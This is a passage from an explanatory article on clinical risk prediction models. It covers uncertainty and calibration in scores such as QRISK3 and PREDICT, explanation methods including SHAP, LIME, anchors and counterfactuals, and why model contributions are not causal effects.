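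Women with a risk of 9–10% in the starting model had a conventional 95% interval of 9.1% to 9.9%. In the final model, 95% of the same women had risks between 4.4% and 16.3%. For men, the range was 4.6% to 15.8%. The threshold for offering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, was 10%, so whether a patient was offered one could depend on the choice of model. Across the women's models, the C statistic rose only from 0.86 to 0.87.

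Only part of that range is uncertainty in the usual sense. Much of the lower end comes from accounting for calendar year, because cardiovascular events were becoming about 4% rarer each year, or about a third rarer over a decade. Pate and colleagues calculated that 3.8 million of the 6.7 million people in England above the statin threshold would fall below it under the final model. Most of that drop comes from the falling event rate, which an updated score could allow for. The upper end comes mostly from the added inputs, and in that case both models can be right, as with the family history.

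Changing the type of model has a similar effect. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compared 19 prediction techniques on 3.6 million English patients. All the models had C statistics of about 0.87, yet a patient with a QRISK3 risk of around 10% could have a predicted risk of 2.9–9.2% in a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and 2.4–7.2% in a neural network.

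Some of these disagreements also arise because several of the models treated patients who left the study early as if they had stayed free of disease. If the true ten-year risk is 20%, spread evenly over the decade, and half the patients move away after five years, the records will contain events for 20% of those who stayed but only 10% of those who left. A model that ignores the difference estimates an average risk of 15%, though it may still rank patients well. QRISK3 allows for incomplete follow-up, so its figure is more trustworthy than a lower one from a model that doesn't.

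To see how these sources of uncertainty combine, Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was cancerous. They varied the modelling method, the definitions of measurements, the handling of missing data and the hospital that supplied the training patients (in Belgium, Italy or Sweden). Then they compared the predictions for the same 100 women:

| What varied | Average width of a woman's 95% range, 400 training patients | Average width, 10,000 training patients | Models that disagreed with the majority decision, 10,000 training patients |
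|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sample of patients | 22 points | 4 points | 1% |
| Sample, method, measurements and hospital | Larger than 22 points | 39 points | 11% |

More data solved the sampling problem but barely reduced the remaining disagreement between the models. Of these tumours, 37% were cancerous, and the ranges would probably be narrower for a rarer outcome. But all the models used the same six inputs, so the experiment left out the disagreement that comes from using different inputs, which Pate and colleagues had studied.

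Measurement error can change the risk estimate even when the model stays the same. If the invented patient's blood pressure reading of 150 were off by 10 in either direction, the estimated risk would be 28% or 37%.

The scores can still be useful. Treating everyone above a threshold can prevent many events in a population, even if two good scores would pick somewhat different people, and Barreñada and colleagues defend the use of prediction models for this reason. But a patient just above the threshold should know that another reputable score might have put them below it.

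### Whether it works for people like me

Whether a tool works for a particular patient depends on its calibration among similar people, in the place and period of use. Suppose a clinic uses the invented formula in a healthier population, where everyone's odds of an event are about half what the formula assumes:

| Person | Risk shown by the formula | Actual risk in this population |
|---|---|---|
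| The reference person, aged 60 | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| The same person at 65 | 11% | 5.7% |
| The patient | 32% | 19% |
| The patient at 75, all else unchanged | 51% | 34% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the tool would recommend treatment even though the patient's actual risk is 19%, below the 20% threshold.

Training a model on local data can make its predicted risks more accurate without much improving how well it ranks people by risk. *Pre-existing and machine learning-based models for cardiovascular risk prediction* tested existing scores on 222,998 Korean adults. A neural network trained on Korean data ranked people only slightly better than the American Pooled Cohort Equations, with a C statistic of 0.751 against 0.738, but its predicted risks were much closer to the observed rates.

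Good average calibration can also hide errors in smaller groups. For example, a predictor might estimate an average risk of 20% both for a group of 800 people and for a group of 200. If 144 people in the larger group (18%) and 56 in the smaller group (28%) have an event, the overall rate is 20%, which matches the prediction. But the predictor has underestimated the smaller group's average risk by 8 percentage points.

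Finding such an error requires data from many patients. If 20 of 100 people in a subgroup have an event, the true frequency could plausibly be from about 12% to 28%. Narrowing that range to within 2 points of 20% takes about 1,500 people. The groups with the most reason to doubt a score often have the least data for checking it. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, guidance by Richard Riley and colleagues in the medical journal *BMJ*, cites a model of emergency care use after chemotherapy whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups. *From bedside to bench* warns that building a separate model for each group can make the predictions even less certain, because each model has a smaller sample.

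Risk varies by location even within one country. In Pate and colleagues' models, the hazard for women was 17% above the regional average in the north-west of England and 11% below it in London. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* reports that QRISK3 predictions for individual patients changed substantially once the researchers allowed for differences between general practices. "People like me" may therefore have to mean people at the same clinic, and few clinics have enough patients with events to check the predictions.

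### Whether to show the uncertainty

Riley's guidance recommends that every clinical prediction model report the uncertainty of its estimates, but it doesn't recommend showing this uncertainty to every patient. The CRASH tool already displays it. For a hypothetical 54-year-old with a head injury, the tool shows a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval accounts only for the uncertainty from limited data, so given the evidence above, it is probably too narrow.

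The interval often makes no difference to a decision that someone must make today. The preventive drug in the earlier example reduces the risk by a quarter, so its expected benefit depends on the average of the plausible risks. If that average is 32%, the expected benefit is 8 percentage points, whether the plausible risks range from 25% to 40% or from 10% to 60%.

The average risk over all the plausible versions of the model can differ slightly from the number on the screen. The guidance describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The standard calculation gives him 5.1%, but the average is 4.7%, so on that figure he would not choose a biopsy.

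The interval is more useful for deciding whether to look for more information. If the threshold is 20%, narrowing an interval of 25% to 40% wouldn't change the recommendation, but narrowing one of 10% to 60% might. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* makes the same point about statins. With a threshold of 10%, an interval of 30% to 95% may be acceptable, while the much narrower interval of 5% to 30% may not be.

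Critics worry that showing uncertainty will confuse patients, make them anxious or reduce their trust. The guidance acknowledges this concern, since a patient who hears that 30 of 100 similar people will die within five years already doesn't know whether they will be one of the 30, and a range around that number adds a second kind of uncertainty. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids also advises caution, because people may find such ranges unpleasant and hard to understand.

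There is little evidence on how much the ranges confuse people. Only five of the 218 findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed compared ways of showing uncertainty, and those concerned tasks such as recalling a number or calculating with it. An earlier review cited in the guidance concluded that reactions depend on the person and on how the clinician presents the information. These differences do not justify hiding the uncertainty from everyone.

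The objection about trust is weaker, because losing trust is only harmful if the prediction deserved that trust. The guidance includes a heart attack model, built on 500 patients, that gave one person a risk of 24% with an interval of 8% to 58%. A patient would be right to trust that prediction less after seeing the interval. The heart age experiments also found that leaving out the interval doesn't guarantee trust.

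A consultant told a relative of someone with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, that the patient had a "70% chance of survival". The relative later told Riley's team that they wondered how reliable that figure was, and thought that knowing the interval around it might have led to different treatment. The relative also accepted that some families would rather not know, especially if only one treatment is available. A clinician could start with the percentage and its time span, say whether the plausible range crosses the threshold for treatment, and give the range to anyone who asks.

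## Why the model gave this number

The invented heart patient's predicted risk is 32%, and the reference person's is 7.6%. A patient who asks "why so high?" wants to know what accounts for the 24.5-percentage-point difference. The usual answer is feature attribution, which divides that difference among the model's inputs.

The formula gives each input's contribution directly on the log-odds scale. The patient's total is 1.75 higher than the reference person's. Smoking adds 0.70, age and blood pressure add 0.40 each, and cholesterol adds 0.25. These contributions are exact, and none depends on the values of the other three inputs.

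Patients think in percentage points, though, and on that scale each input's contribution depends on the others. The curve that converts log-odds into a probability is shallow near zero and gets steeper up to 50%, so in that range the same change in log-odds adds more points when the risk is already higher. This is why smoking added about 7 points to the reference person's risk but accounted for 13 points of the patient's. Changing each input on its own in the reference person's profile adds a total of 15.2 points, while changing each on its own in the patient's profile removes a total of 34.3. Neither total equals the 24.5-point gap between the two people's risks.

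### Averaging over every order

Game theorists have a similar problem when they divide a team's winnings among players who achieve more together than apart. Lloyd Shapley's solution was to let the players join in every possible order, record what each one adds on joining, and take the average. Four inputs can join in 24 orders, and smoking is equally likely to come first, second, third or last:

| Inputs counted before smoking | Points that smoking adds |
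|---|---|
| None | 6.6 |
| One (average of three cases) | 8.6 |
| Two (average of three cases) | 10.8 |
| All three | 13.1 |
| Average of the four rows | 9.8 |

The general formula for the Shapley value of an input *i* is:

value of *i* = sum over all sets S of the other inputs of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and *i*) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs and |S| is the number of inputs in the set S. The term v(S) is the predicted risk of a person who has the patient's values for the inputs in S and the reference person's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. For smoking, this fraction is 1/4 when S is empty or contains all three other inputs, and 1/12 for each of the other six sets. The same calculation gives 5.6 points each to age and blood pressure and 3.5 to cholesterol, and the four values add up to 24.5.

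Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They proved that only Shapley values meet all three of the following conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction. An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, that input's contribution must not fall.

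The proof determines how to average, but someone still has to choose the scale, the reference person and the value that replaces an absent input. The scale hardly matters for this patient, since smoking is assigned 40% of the gap whether the gap is measured in log-odds or percentage points. The choice of reference person or replacement value can change the answer completely.

An exact calculation needs a prediction for every combination of inputs, which means 16 predictions for the invented formula, 8,192 for the 13 inputs of the Cleveland data and more than a billion for 30 inputs. Software therefore uses shortcuts for particular types of model or tries only a sample of the combinations. Sampling gives slightly different contributions each time the tool runs on the same patient, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out.

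SHAP is now the standard explanation method in clinical research. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found that 56 (29.5%) of the surgical studies it reviewed used an explanation method, most often SHAP.

### Compared with whom

A contribution is always a comparison with someone. The patient and the formula are the same in every row of this table, which shows contributions in percentage points:

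| Reference person | Their risk | Age | Blood pressure | Smoking | Cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, non-smoker, pressure 130, cholesterol 5 | 7.6% | +5.6 | +5.6 | +9.8 | +3.5 |
| The same, but aged 65 | 10.9% | 0 | +6.3 | +11.0 | +3.9 |
| Aged 70, smoker, pressure 140, cholesterol 5 | 31.0% | −8.6 | +4.3 | 0 | +5.4 |

In the last row, smoking contributes nothing because the reference person also smokes. The patient's age of 65 lowers the risk. All three rows are correct, but the second is probably the most useful for someone who wants to know what is wrong apart from getting older.

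One option is to compare the patient with a reference person who has the values of a typical healthy patient, as in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026). Most SHAP software instead compares the patient with a sample of people, known as the background data, and averages the results. If half of the background people were like the first row and half like the last, smoking would contribute 4.9 points. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that replacing the background data can change the explanation even when the patient and model stay the same.

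The background is often the model's training data, which can be a strange comparison for a patient. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains a heart disease model's prediction for one person, patient 22. The contributions add up to −19 percentage points, which puts the predicted risk 36% below the average. The average must therefore be about 53%, which is high because so many people in the data had heart disease. Patient 22's chart is made up largely of reassuring bars, even though the predicted risk is about 33%.

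Changes elsewhere in the population can also alter the explanation of a patient's prediction. *VARSHAP* (2025) compares models trained on two artificial datasets that differed only in one group of patients. For a patient far from that group, the SHAP contribution of one input switched from positive to negative. The paper presents this as a flaw in SHAP. It is a flaw if the user wants to know how the model behaves for similar patients, but a comparison with the population should change when the population does.

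### Explaining a simpler copy

Another approach is to build a simpler model that gives nearly the same predictions, called a surrogate, and explain that instead. *Petal-X* does this for SCORE2. The researchers took 1,762 people from the Framingham study, calculated their SCORE2 risks for a moderate-risk country, and fitted a plain weighted sum to the results. They rescaled each input to run from 0, the best value in its range, to 1, the worst. In the model for men, the most each factor can add is:

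- 8.7 points for age (from 45 to 70)
- 5.8 points for systolic pressure (from 100 to 180)
- 3.7 points for smoking
- 2.2 points for non-HDL cholesterol, which is total minus HDL cholesterol (from 3 to 7)

A 65-year-old man who smokes, with a blood pressure of 150 and a non-HDL cholesterol of 5, gets 7.0 percentage points for age, 3.6 for blood pressure, 3.7 for smoking and 1.1 for cholesterol. His risk is the total, 15.4%. The tool draws each factor as a flower petal whose area represents its points.

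The surrogate ranks people in almost the same order as SCORE2, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for men and 0.96 for women, slightly better than the printed charts. But it adds the same 3.7 points for every man who smokes, whereas in a formula like SCORE2 smoking adds more to a risk that is already high. It also gives a risk of zero to a man with the best value for every input, while SCORE2 gives him 1.3%.

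The drawing introduces another error because the designers rounded the weights to divide each petal into whole lobes that are easy to count. In the women's surrogate, cholesterol can add at most 0.4 points, which is too little for a single lobe. The designers gave it one anyway, so the picture shows cholesterol adding up to 1.1 points, nearly three times as much. The rank correlation was still higher than the printed chart's, so a surrogate can rank people well even when it greatly exaggerates one factor.

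The researchers then compared the flowers with the standard charts in an experiment with 88 healthcare students, nearly all of whom had experience with chronically ill patients. Students who used the flowers were faster at naming the changeable factor that contributed most or least (by a median of 10.2 seconds) and at choosing which of two changes would lower the risk more (by 4.1 seconds). They also made slightly fewer errors on both tasks, but these differences were not statistically significant. They were worse at reading the total risk, with an average error of 5.4 against 2.7, because the number wasn't printed on the flower and they had to add up the areas. Printing the number would fix this problem. The two groups rated trust and transparency similarly. The experiment suggests that the flower makes comparing factors quicker, at least for students, but no patients took part.

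LIME, the best-known alternative to SHAP, builds a simple surrogate model for one patient at a time. It creates many altered copies of the patient's data, gets the original model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to those predictions, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the patient. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Unlike SHAP contributions, they don't have to add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and a reference person's.

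### If-then rules

Some users only want to know what put them above the threshold. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced a method that answers with a rule called an anchor, a short list of conditions that the patient meets and that nearly guarantee the model's decision. When the tool keeps those conditions fixed and redraws the patient's other features from realistic data, the decision must stay the same at least 95% of the time.

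The search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that makes the decision most stable. Suppose the decision is whether the invented patient's risk is above 20%. "Smoker" alone is not enough, because the reference person would have a risk of only 14.2% as a smoker. "Smoker aged 65 or over" is still not enough, because a 65-year-old smoker with the reference person's blood pressure and cholesterol has a risk of 19.8%. Once "blood pressure of 150 or over" is added, everyone who fits the rule has a risk above 20% unless their cholesterol is below about 3.5. If fewer than 5% of them have cholesterol that low, the rule is an anchor.

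Cholesterol adds 3.5 points to the patient's risk, but the rule leaves it out because the decision would almost certainly be the same without it. The rule also doesn't show how far above the threshold the patient is. Ribeiro and colleagues note that patients close to a threshold may need longer rules.

An anchor also comes with its coverage, the share of people it applies to. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) gives an example from health records, a rule for predicted death that held 96% of the time and covered 22% of cases. In the original user study, participants shown anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more accurately, and with less effort, than those shown weighted lists.

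However, two anchors can contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original experiments on data about income, reoffending and loans. In every dataset, some anchors made for different people overlapped but led to opposite predictions. A person who fits both anchors gets only one prediction, so one of the anchors must be wrong for them. The 95% standard allows such exceptions, but a patient who reads "if you smoke and are over 65, your risk is high" won't expect any.

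### The patient's list and the model's list

SHAP ranks the factors behind one patient's prediction. If the software averages the size of the contributions over many patients, it also ranks the factors for the whole model. The two rankings can look alike on a screen but differ greatly. In PREDICT, age alone ranks people by risk nearly as well as the full model, with a C statistic of 0.69 against 0.73, according to Merry and colleagues, so age comes first in the ranking for the whole model. But for the 55-year-old woman described earlier, age lowers the total by 0.09, while diabetes raises it by 0.54, so it would be wrong to tell her that age is the main factor in her prediction.

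The opposite mistake is to dismiss a factor because it ranks low on the model's list. If one person in ten smokes, smoking adds an average of only 0.07 to the log-odds in the invented formula. A difference of 1 in cholesterol changes the log-odds by 0.25, so cholesterol could easily rank above smoking overall, even though smoking matters far more for a smoker. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the same warning about rare but important factors.

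### Inputs that rise and fall together

When a contribution is split among related inputs, each input can look unimportant. Suppose the developers of the invented formula add a second blood pressure reading that is nearly always equal to the first, and give each reading half of the old weight. The patient's risk is still 32%, but blood pressure now appears as two contributions of 0.20 in log-odds instead of one of 0.40, and cholesterol, at 0.25, ranks above both. A display can avoid this problem by adding up the contributions of related inputs before ranking them.

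Correlation also makes it harder to choose a replacement for an absent input. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the values expected given the inputs already counted, but they usually simplify the calculation by treating the inputs as independent. This simplification can change the result a lot. Suppose the formula also includes body mass index (BMI), with a weight of zero, and people with the patient's BMI have an average blood pressure of 140.

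If the tool treats the inputs as independent, BMI contributes nothing and blood pressure contributes 0.40. If it uses expected values given the known inputs, knowing the BMI raises the expected pressure from 130 to 140, which adds 0.20 to the prediction. BMI contributes 0.20 when it is added before blood pressure and nothing when it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.10, and blood pressure's is 0.30. BMI now has a contribution even though changing it would never change the prediction.

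The independent version stays closer to the formula, but it requires predictions for combinations of inputs that rarely occur in real people, such as a reading of 150 followed a minute later by one of 130. A flexible model may give odd predictions for these combinations because its training data contained none. The independent version is still usually better for explaining why the model gave this number, because it never gives credit to an input that the model doesn't use.

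### Two methods, one patient

Padmanabhan and colleagues also explained patient 22 with LIME. The two methods agreed that a flat ST slope, a feature of the exercise electrocardiogram, raised the predicted risk. They disagreed about what lowered it most:

| Factor | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ST slope | +0.14 | +0.19 |
| Chest pain, type 2 | −0.15 (largest reduction) | −0.02 |
| No chest pain during exercise | A smaller reduction, if any | −0.13 (largest reduction) |

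The type of chest pain is a doubtful explanation anyway. The researchers' table describes type 2 as atypical angina, but Pattabhi found that this order of labels was reversed in the Cleveland data. If this dataset has the same error, patient 22's pain was not angina, and the lower risk would be much less surprising.

Disagreements like this are common. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had seen explanations of the same prediction disagree, for instance about which factors mattered most or whether a factor raised or lowered the result. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite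 method, or did not know how to decide.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. A SHAP contribution measures how far the patient's value has moved the prediction from the reference. A LIME weight is closer to a slope, or how much the prediction would change if the value changed a little. If the invented patient had a cholesterol of exactly 5 mmol/L, the SHAP contribution of cholesterol would be zero, because the reference person has the same value, but the slope would still be about 5 points for each extra mmol/L. A doctor needs the SHAP contribution to decide whether cholesterol explains the high risk, and the slope to judge how much a different reading would matter.

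Other disagreements are too small to matter. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) reports a case from the Cleveland data in which two methods based on Shapley's idea gave cholesterol opposite signs, and warns that the error could direct treatment at the wrong factor. The methods were dividing up an interaction between three inputs that contributed only about one percentage point in total. Cholesterol's share was +0.3 points with one method and −0.4 with the other, and both are too small to justify changing a treatment.

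The intensive care clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed could ignore such conflicts because they would examine the patient anyway. A patient reading an explanation at home has no examination to check it against. If two reasonable methods disagree about the main factor, a tool's designers should either find out why or show the patient only what both methods support.

### Contributions are not causes

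A contribution chart for PREDICT would show aspirin and other anti-clotting drugs as raising the risk, just like blood pressure tablets. Taking anti-clotting drugs multiplies the predicted hazard by 1.12 for women and 1.10 for men. A patient could easily conclude that the drugs are harmful and stop taking them.

The error can also make a dangerous condition look protective. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a well-known model that predicted a lower risk of complications for patients with asthma. These patients did better because hospitals treated them more aggressively. An attribution method would correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor who concluded that asthma itself makes complications less likely might send the patient home.

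Even for smoking, which does cause heart disease, the contribution doesn't measure how much quitting would lower the risk. The invented patient's chart shows 9.8 points for smoking, but changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the formula lowers the predicted risk by 13.1 points. Neither number measures the effect of actually quitting, which the formula doesn't contain. It is accurate to tell the patient that "smoking accounts for 9.8 points of the difference between your predicted risk and that of a healthy 60-year-old", but not that "smoking gives you 9.8 points of risk".

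### Using a model that people can read

Many of these problems come from explaining a complicated model with a second, simpler calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use models that people can read, because explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause serious harm. If the model is a short weighted sum, its weights show exactly how it calculates the risk, so there is no need for an approximation that might differ from the model. A doctor can also notice the odd weight for blood pressure tablets before any patient sees it.

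The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate, but the evidence for this is weak for heart risk scores based on ordinary patient records. In the large heart surgery comparison described earlier, tree-based models ranked patients only slightly better than the established score. Magouliotis and colleagues also cite a broad review that found no consistent advantage for machine learning over logistic regression. Logistic regression did best in one of the six heart surgery studies they tabulate. The objection is much stronger for electrocardiogram traces and scans, which can't be reduced to a short list of meaningful inputs. An approximate explanation may be the only kind available for those.

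Simple arithmetic also doesn't guarantee that people can understand a model. Merry and colleagues give the example of a weighted sum with 10,000 inputs, where anyone can look up a single weight but nobody can grasp how they all combine. They distinguish a model that someone could explain from one that someone has explained, and they explained PREDICT in 12 statements about single inputs, four about groups of inputs and one about the whole model. They wrote these statements for researchers, so a patient would need another version.

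Putting a formula into words can introduce errors, as it did in their own explanation, which they drafted with generative AI and checked by hand against the original publications. It states that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the hazard ratios printed just below, 1.09 and 1.08, mean 8–9%. It also states that diabetes roughly doubles the hazard at age 40, but the weights they list give a hazard ratio of about 2.5 for a 40-year-old woman. Readers can find these mistakes with a calculator because PREDICT's weights are public, whereas they would have had to trust the same sentences about an opaque model.

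## Which factors could be changed, and by how much

Smoking accounts for 9.8 points of the gap between the invented heart patient and the reference person, but that figure is not the patient's risk without smoking. Many risk calculators let the user find that risk by changing an input and reading the new output, a step known as a what-if query. For the patient, a 65-year-old smoker with a systolic pressure of 150 and a cholesterol of 6, the formula gives these results:

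| Edit | Predicted risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | |
| "Smoker" to "non-smoker" | 19.0% | 13.1 points |
| Pressure from 150 to 130 | 24.0% | 8.0 points |
| Both | 13.6% | 18.5 points |

Making both changes lowers the predicted risk by 18.5 points, less than the 21.1 points the separate reductions add up to. Each change multiplies the odds in this formula. Removing smoking halves them and lowering blood pressure cuts them by a third, so the two together leave a third of the original odds. For someone who already doesn't smoke, lowering blood pressure removes 5.4 points instead of 8.0, because their risk is lower to begin with. A display should therefore recalculate the risk whenever the user selects more than one change.

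### Searching for the smallest change

A what-if query only helps users who know which input to edit. With a counterfactual explanation, the user sets a target, such as a risk below 20%, and a computer searches for a small set of changes that reaches it. Wachter and colleagues set out the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The search leaves the model as it is and looks for the altered inputs x′ that minimise

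λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the patient's real values, x′ for the altered values, f(x′) for the prediction they produce, and y′ for the target prediction. The squared term penalises missing the target, and d measures how far the altered values are from the real ones. The software raises the weight λ step by step until the prediction is close enough to the target.

Years of age and units of blood pressure are not directly comparable, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the amount that the input typically varies between people. Suppose this is 10 years for age, 10 for systolic pressure and 1 for cholesterol, and a change in smoking status counts as 1. Any of the following would bring the patient's risk just below 20%:

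| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Age 57 instead of 65 | 0.8 |
| Non-smoker instead of smoker | 1.0 |
| Cholesterol 3.4 instead of 6 | 2.6 |
| Pressure 130 and cholesterol 5 | 3.0 |
| Pressure 118 instead of 150 | 3.2 |

A search for the smallest change that would alter a prediction can return an impossible one, such as being eight years younger, so developers have to limit the search to modifiable factors.

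Tools that search for changes that would alter a prediction also have to limit the search to plausible values. When Wachter and colleagues tried a cruder distance measure on a model of law students' grades, the search returned a previous grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Restricting each input to the range in the training data prevents this, but a possible value can still be useless as advice. For a diabetes model, the explanations gave the insulin level that women would need to have two hours into a test. These values were correct for the model, but people can't simply choose their insulin level.

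Advice can also be dangerous even if every value is possible. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes a chatbot that turns counterfactuals for heart risk into recommendations. The paper gives the example of telling an 80-year-old with heart disease to take up intensive running, and recommends checking each result against rules based on medical knowledge before anyone sees it.

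### Offering several routes

The smallest plausible change may still be one that the patient can't manage. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a tool called DiCE that searches for several counterfactuals at once and rewards them for differing from each other. It minimises

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the patient − λ₂ × diversity

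The "miss" is zero once a counterfactual is safely past the threshold, so there is no reward for larger changes than necessary. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the diversity term is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are one unit apart, and close to 1 if they are very different. Users can specify which inputs may change and within what range. Afterwards, the software undoes small changes that don't affect the result.

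With age fixed, a set of alternatives for the invented patient might contain "non-smoker" and "blood pressure 130 with cholesterol 5". Either would bring the risk to just below 20%, but a patient who has repeatedly failed to quit smoking may find the second more useful.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, loans, credit and bail. Even when they requested ten counterfactuals at a time, nearly all of DiCE's were distinct and reached the target, whereas simpler methods returned more duplicates or failures as the number requested grew. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the person's real data. No users took part, so the tests don't show whether people find a varied set more helpful.

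One of DiCE's suggestions for earning more was to get married, because married people in the data had higher incomes and the model had learned that correlation. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) still describes DiCE as well suited to healthcare, where the same kind of mistake could affect someone's treatment.

### Exact answers for the Framingham score

If a score is a simple table of points, a computer can find exactly which factors explain a patient's score and which changes would alter it. Bezerra and colleagues rewrote the Framingham score as logical rules, such as "if the patient smokes, add 4 points", and gave them to a solver, a program that checks whether any patient could meet a given set of conditions.

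To find sufficient reasons for a risk category, the solver drops the patient's inputs one at a time, leaving each one out if the remaining inputs still guarantee the category. Unlike an anchor, the resulting rule has no exceptions. The paper's example is a 70-year-old non-smoker with diabetes, an untreated systolic pressure of 170, a total cholesterol of 283 mg/dL and an HDL cholesterol of 30. He has 26 points, and men with 15 or more are at high risk. The method gives his age, blood pressure and diabetes as the reasons. His total cholesterol adds 4 points, more than his blood pressure or diabetes, but he would be at high risk even with the best possible cholesterol.

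The same patient can have more than one set of sufficient reasons. In the men's table, his age and blood pressure guarantee at least 15 points (14 plus 3, minus 2 for the best HDL level), so "a man of 70 with a pressure of 170" would be an equally valid explanation that leaves out diabetes. The solver probably listed diabetes because it had already dropped his sex, and women have a different table.

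To find a minimal change, the solver keeps as many of the patient's modifiable inputs fixed as it can while still allowing a lower risk category. The other modifiable inputs have to change. Bezerra and colleagues ran both procedures on all 22,000 possible combinations of inputs. About 78% of the sufficient reasons contained five or more inputs, while 47% of the minimal changes involved one input and 35% involved two. Systolic pressure appeared in 44% of all minimal changes, total cholesterol in 42% and smoking in 13%. These percentages don't describe real patients, because rare combinations count as much as common ones.

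The method lists which inputs to change but not the values they must reach, which can make a change look easier than it is. If he still has diabetes, the 70-year-old man can reach moderate risk only with an untreated blood pressure below 120 and much better cholesterol. He would need either a total below 160 with an HDL of at least 50, or a total below 200 with an HDL of at least 60. In every row of the men's table, a treated pressure scores 2 points more than the same pressure untreated, so if he took blood pressure tablets, even perfect readings would leave him at 15 points, which is still high risk.

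Blood pressure treatment appeared in 31% of the minimal changes. Being on treatment only adds points, so the change must be to stop treatment. The solver's answer is correct for the points table, but as advice it could lead people to stop taking drugs that protect them.

### Being a non-smoker and stopping smoking

What-if queries and counterfactual explanations both compare the patient with other people. Changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" gives the risk for non-smokers with the patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol, which statisticians write as P(event | non-smoker). But the patient wants to know their own risk if they quit, P(event | do(stop smoking)). The "do" notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks an action rather than an observed fact.

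Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method uses no causal model. They wanted to show how much an explanation could achieve without one, for example by helping people find errors in their data, but they thought that medical professionals choosing a treatment might need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) makes the related point that DiCE searches a model trained on data rather than a causal model.

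Confounding is one reason why the two probabilities differ. Suppose poverty raises heart risk and is more common among smokers, but the model has no input for it:

| Group | Share in poverty | Risk if poor | Risk if not poor | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 60% | 30% | 20% | 26% |
| Non-smokers | 20% | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| Smokers after quitting | 60% | 20% | 10% | 16% |

A what-if query about quitting smoking would show the risk dropping from 26% to 12%. But 4 points of that drop come from differences in poverty, which quitting doesn't change, so the actual risk would fall only to 16% even if quitting removed all the harm from smoking.

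Patra (2026), in *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, looked for this kind of error in the Framingham data. People with a systolic pressure near 132 had a ten-year risk 4.14 points higher than people with a pressure near 112. After adjustment for age, sex, weight and smoking, the estimated effect of that difference in pressure was 3.40 points. Patra suggests that standard calculators may therefore overstate the benefit of treatment. However, the larger figure is unadjusted, while the calculators already include age, sex and smoking. The gap between the two figures is evidence of confounding, but it doesn't measure the error in a calculator's answer to a what-if query.

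Past exposure is another reason. Many non-smokers never smoked, whereas someone who quits at 65 may have smoked for decades. The model may also include some of the resulting damage as a separate predictor. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model of COVID-19 deaths based on the records of more than 17 million British adults. Current smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers, probably because the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs hides the harm that smoking does to the lungs. Policymakers at first took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

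Treatment can make a dangerous illness look protective, as in the earlier asthma example. The model in that example was one of several that researchers built in the 1990s to predict which hospital patients with pneumonia would die. They hoped that patients with a low predicted risk could safely be treated at home. The low predictions were correct for asthma patients who received intensive hospital care. But the decision about where to treat them depended on their risk of death if treated at home, P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), which was probably much higher.

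Treatment that starts later has a similar effect. QRISK3's developers ignored statins that patients began taking during the study. A person's predicted risk may therefore be low partly because similar people went on to take statins, and their risk without statins may be higher than predicted.

Some inputs are only markers, like the blood pressure tablets in PREDICT. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that fitting the model only to untreated people would not help, because they probably had less history of high blood pressure to begin with.

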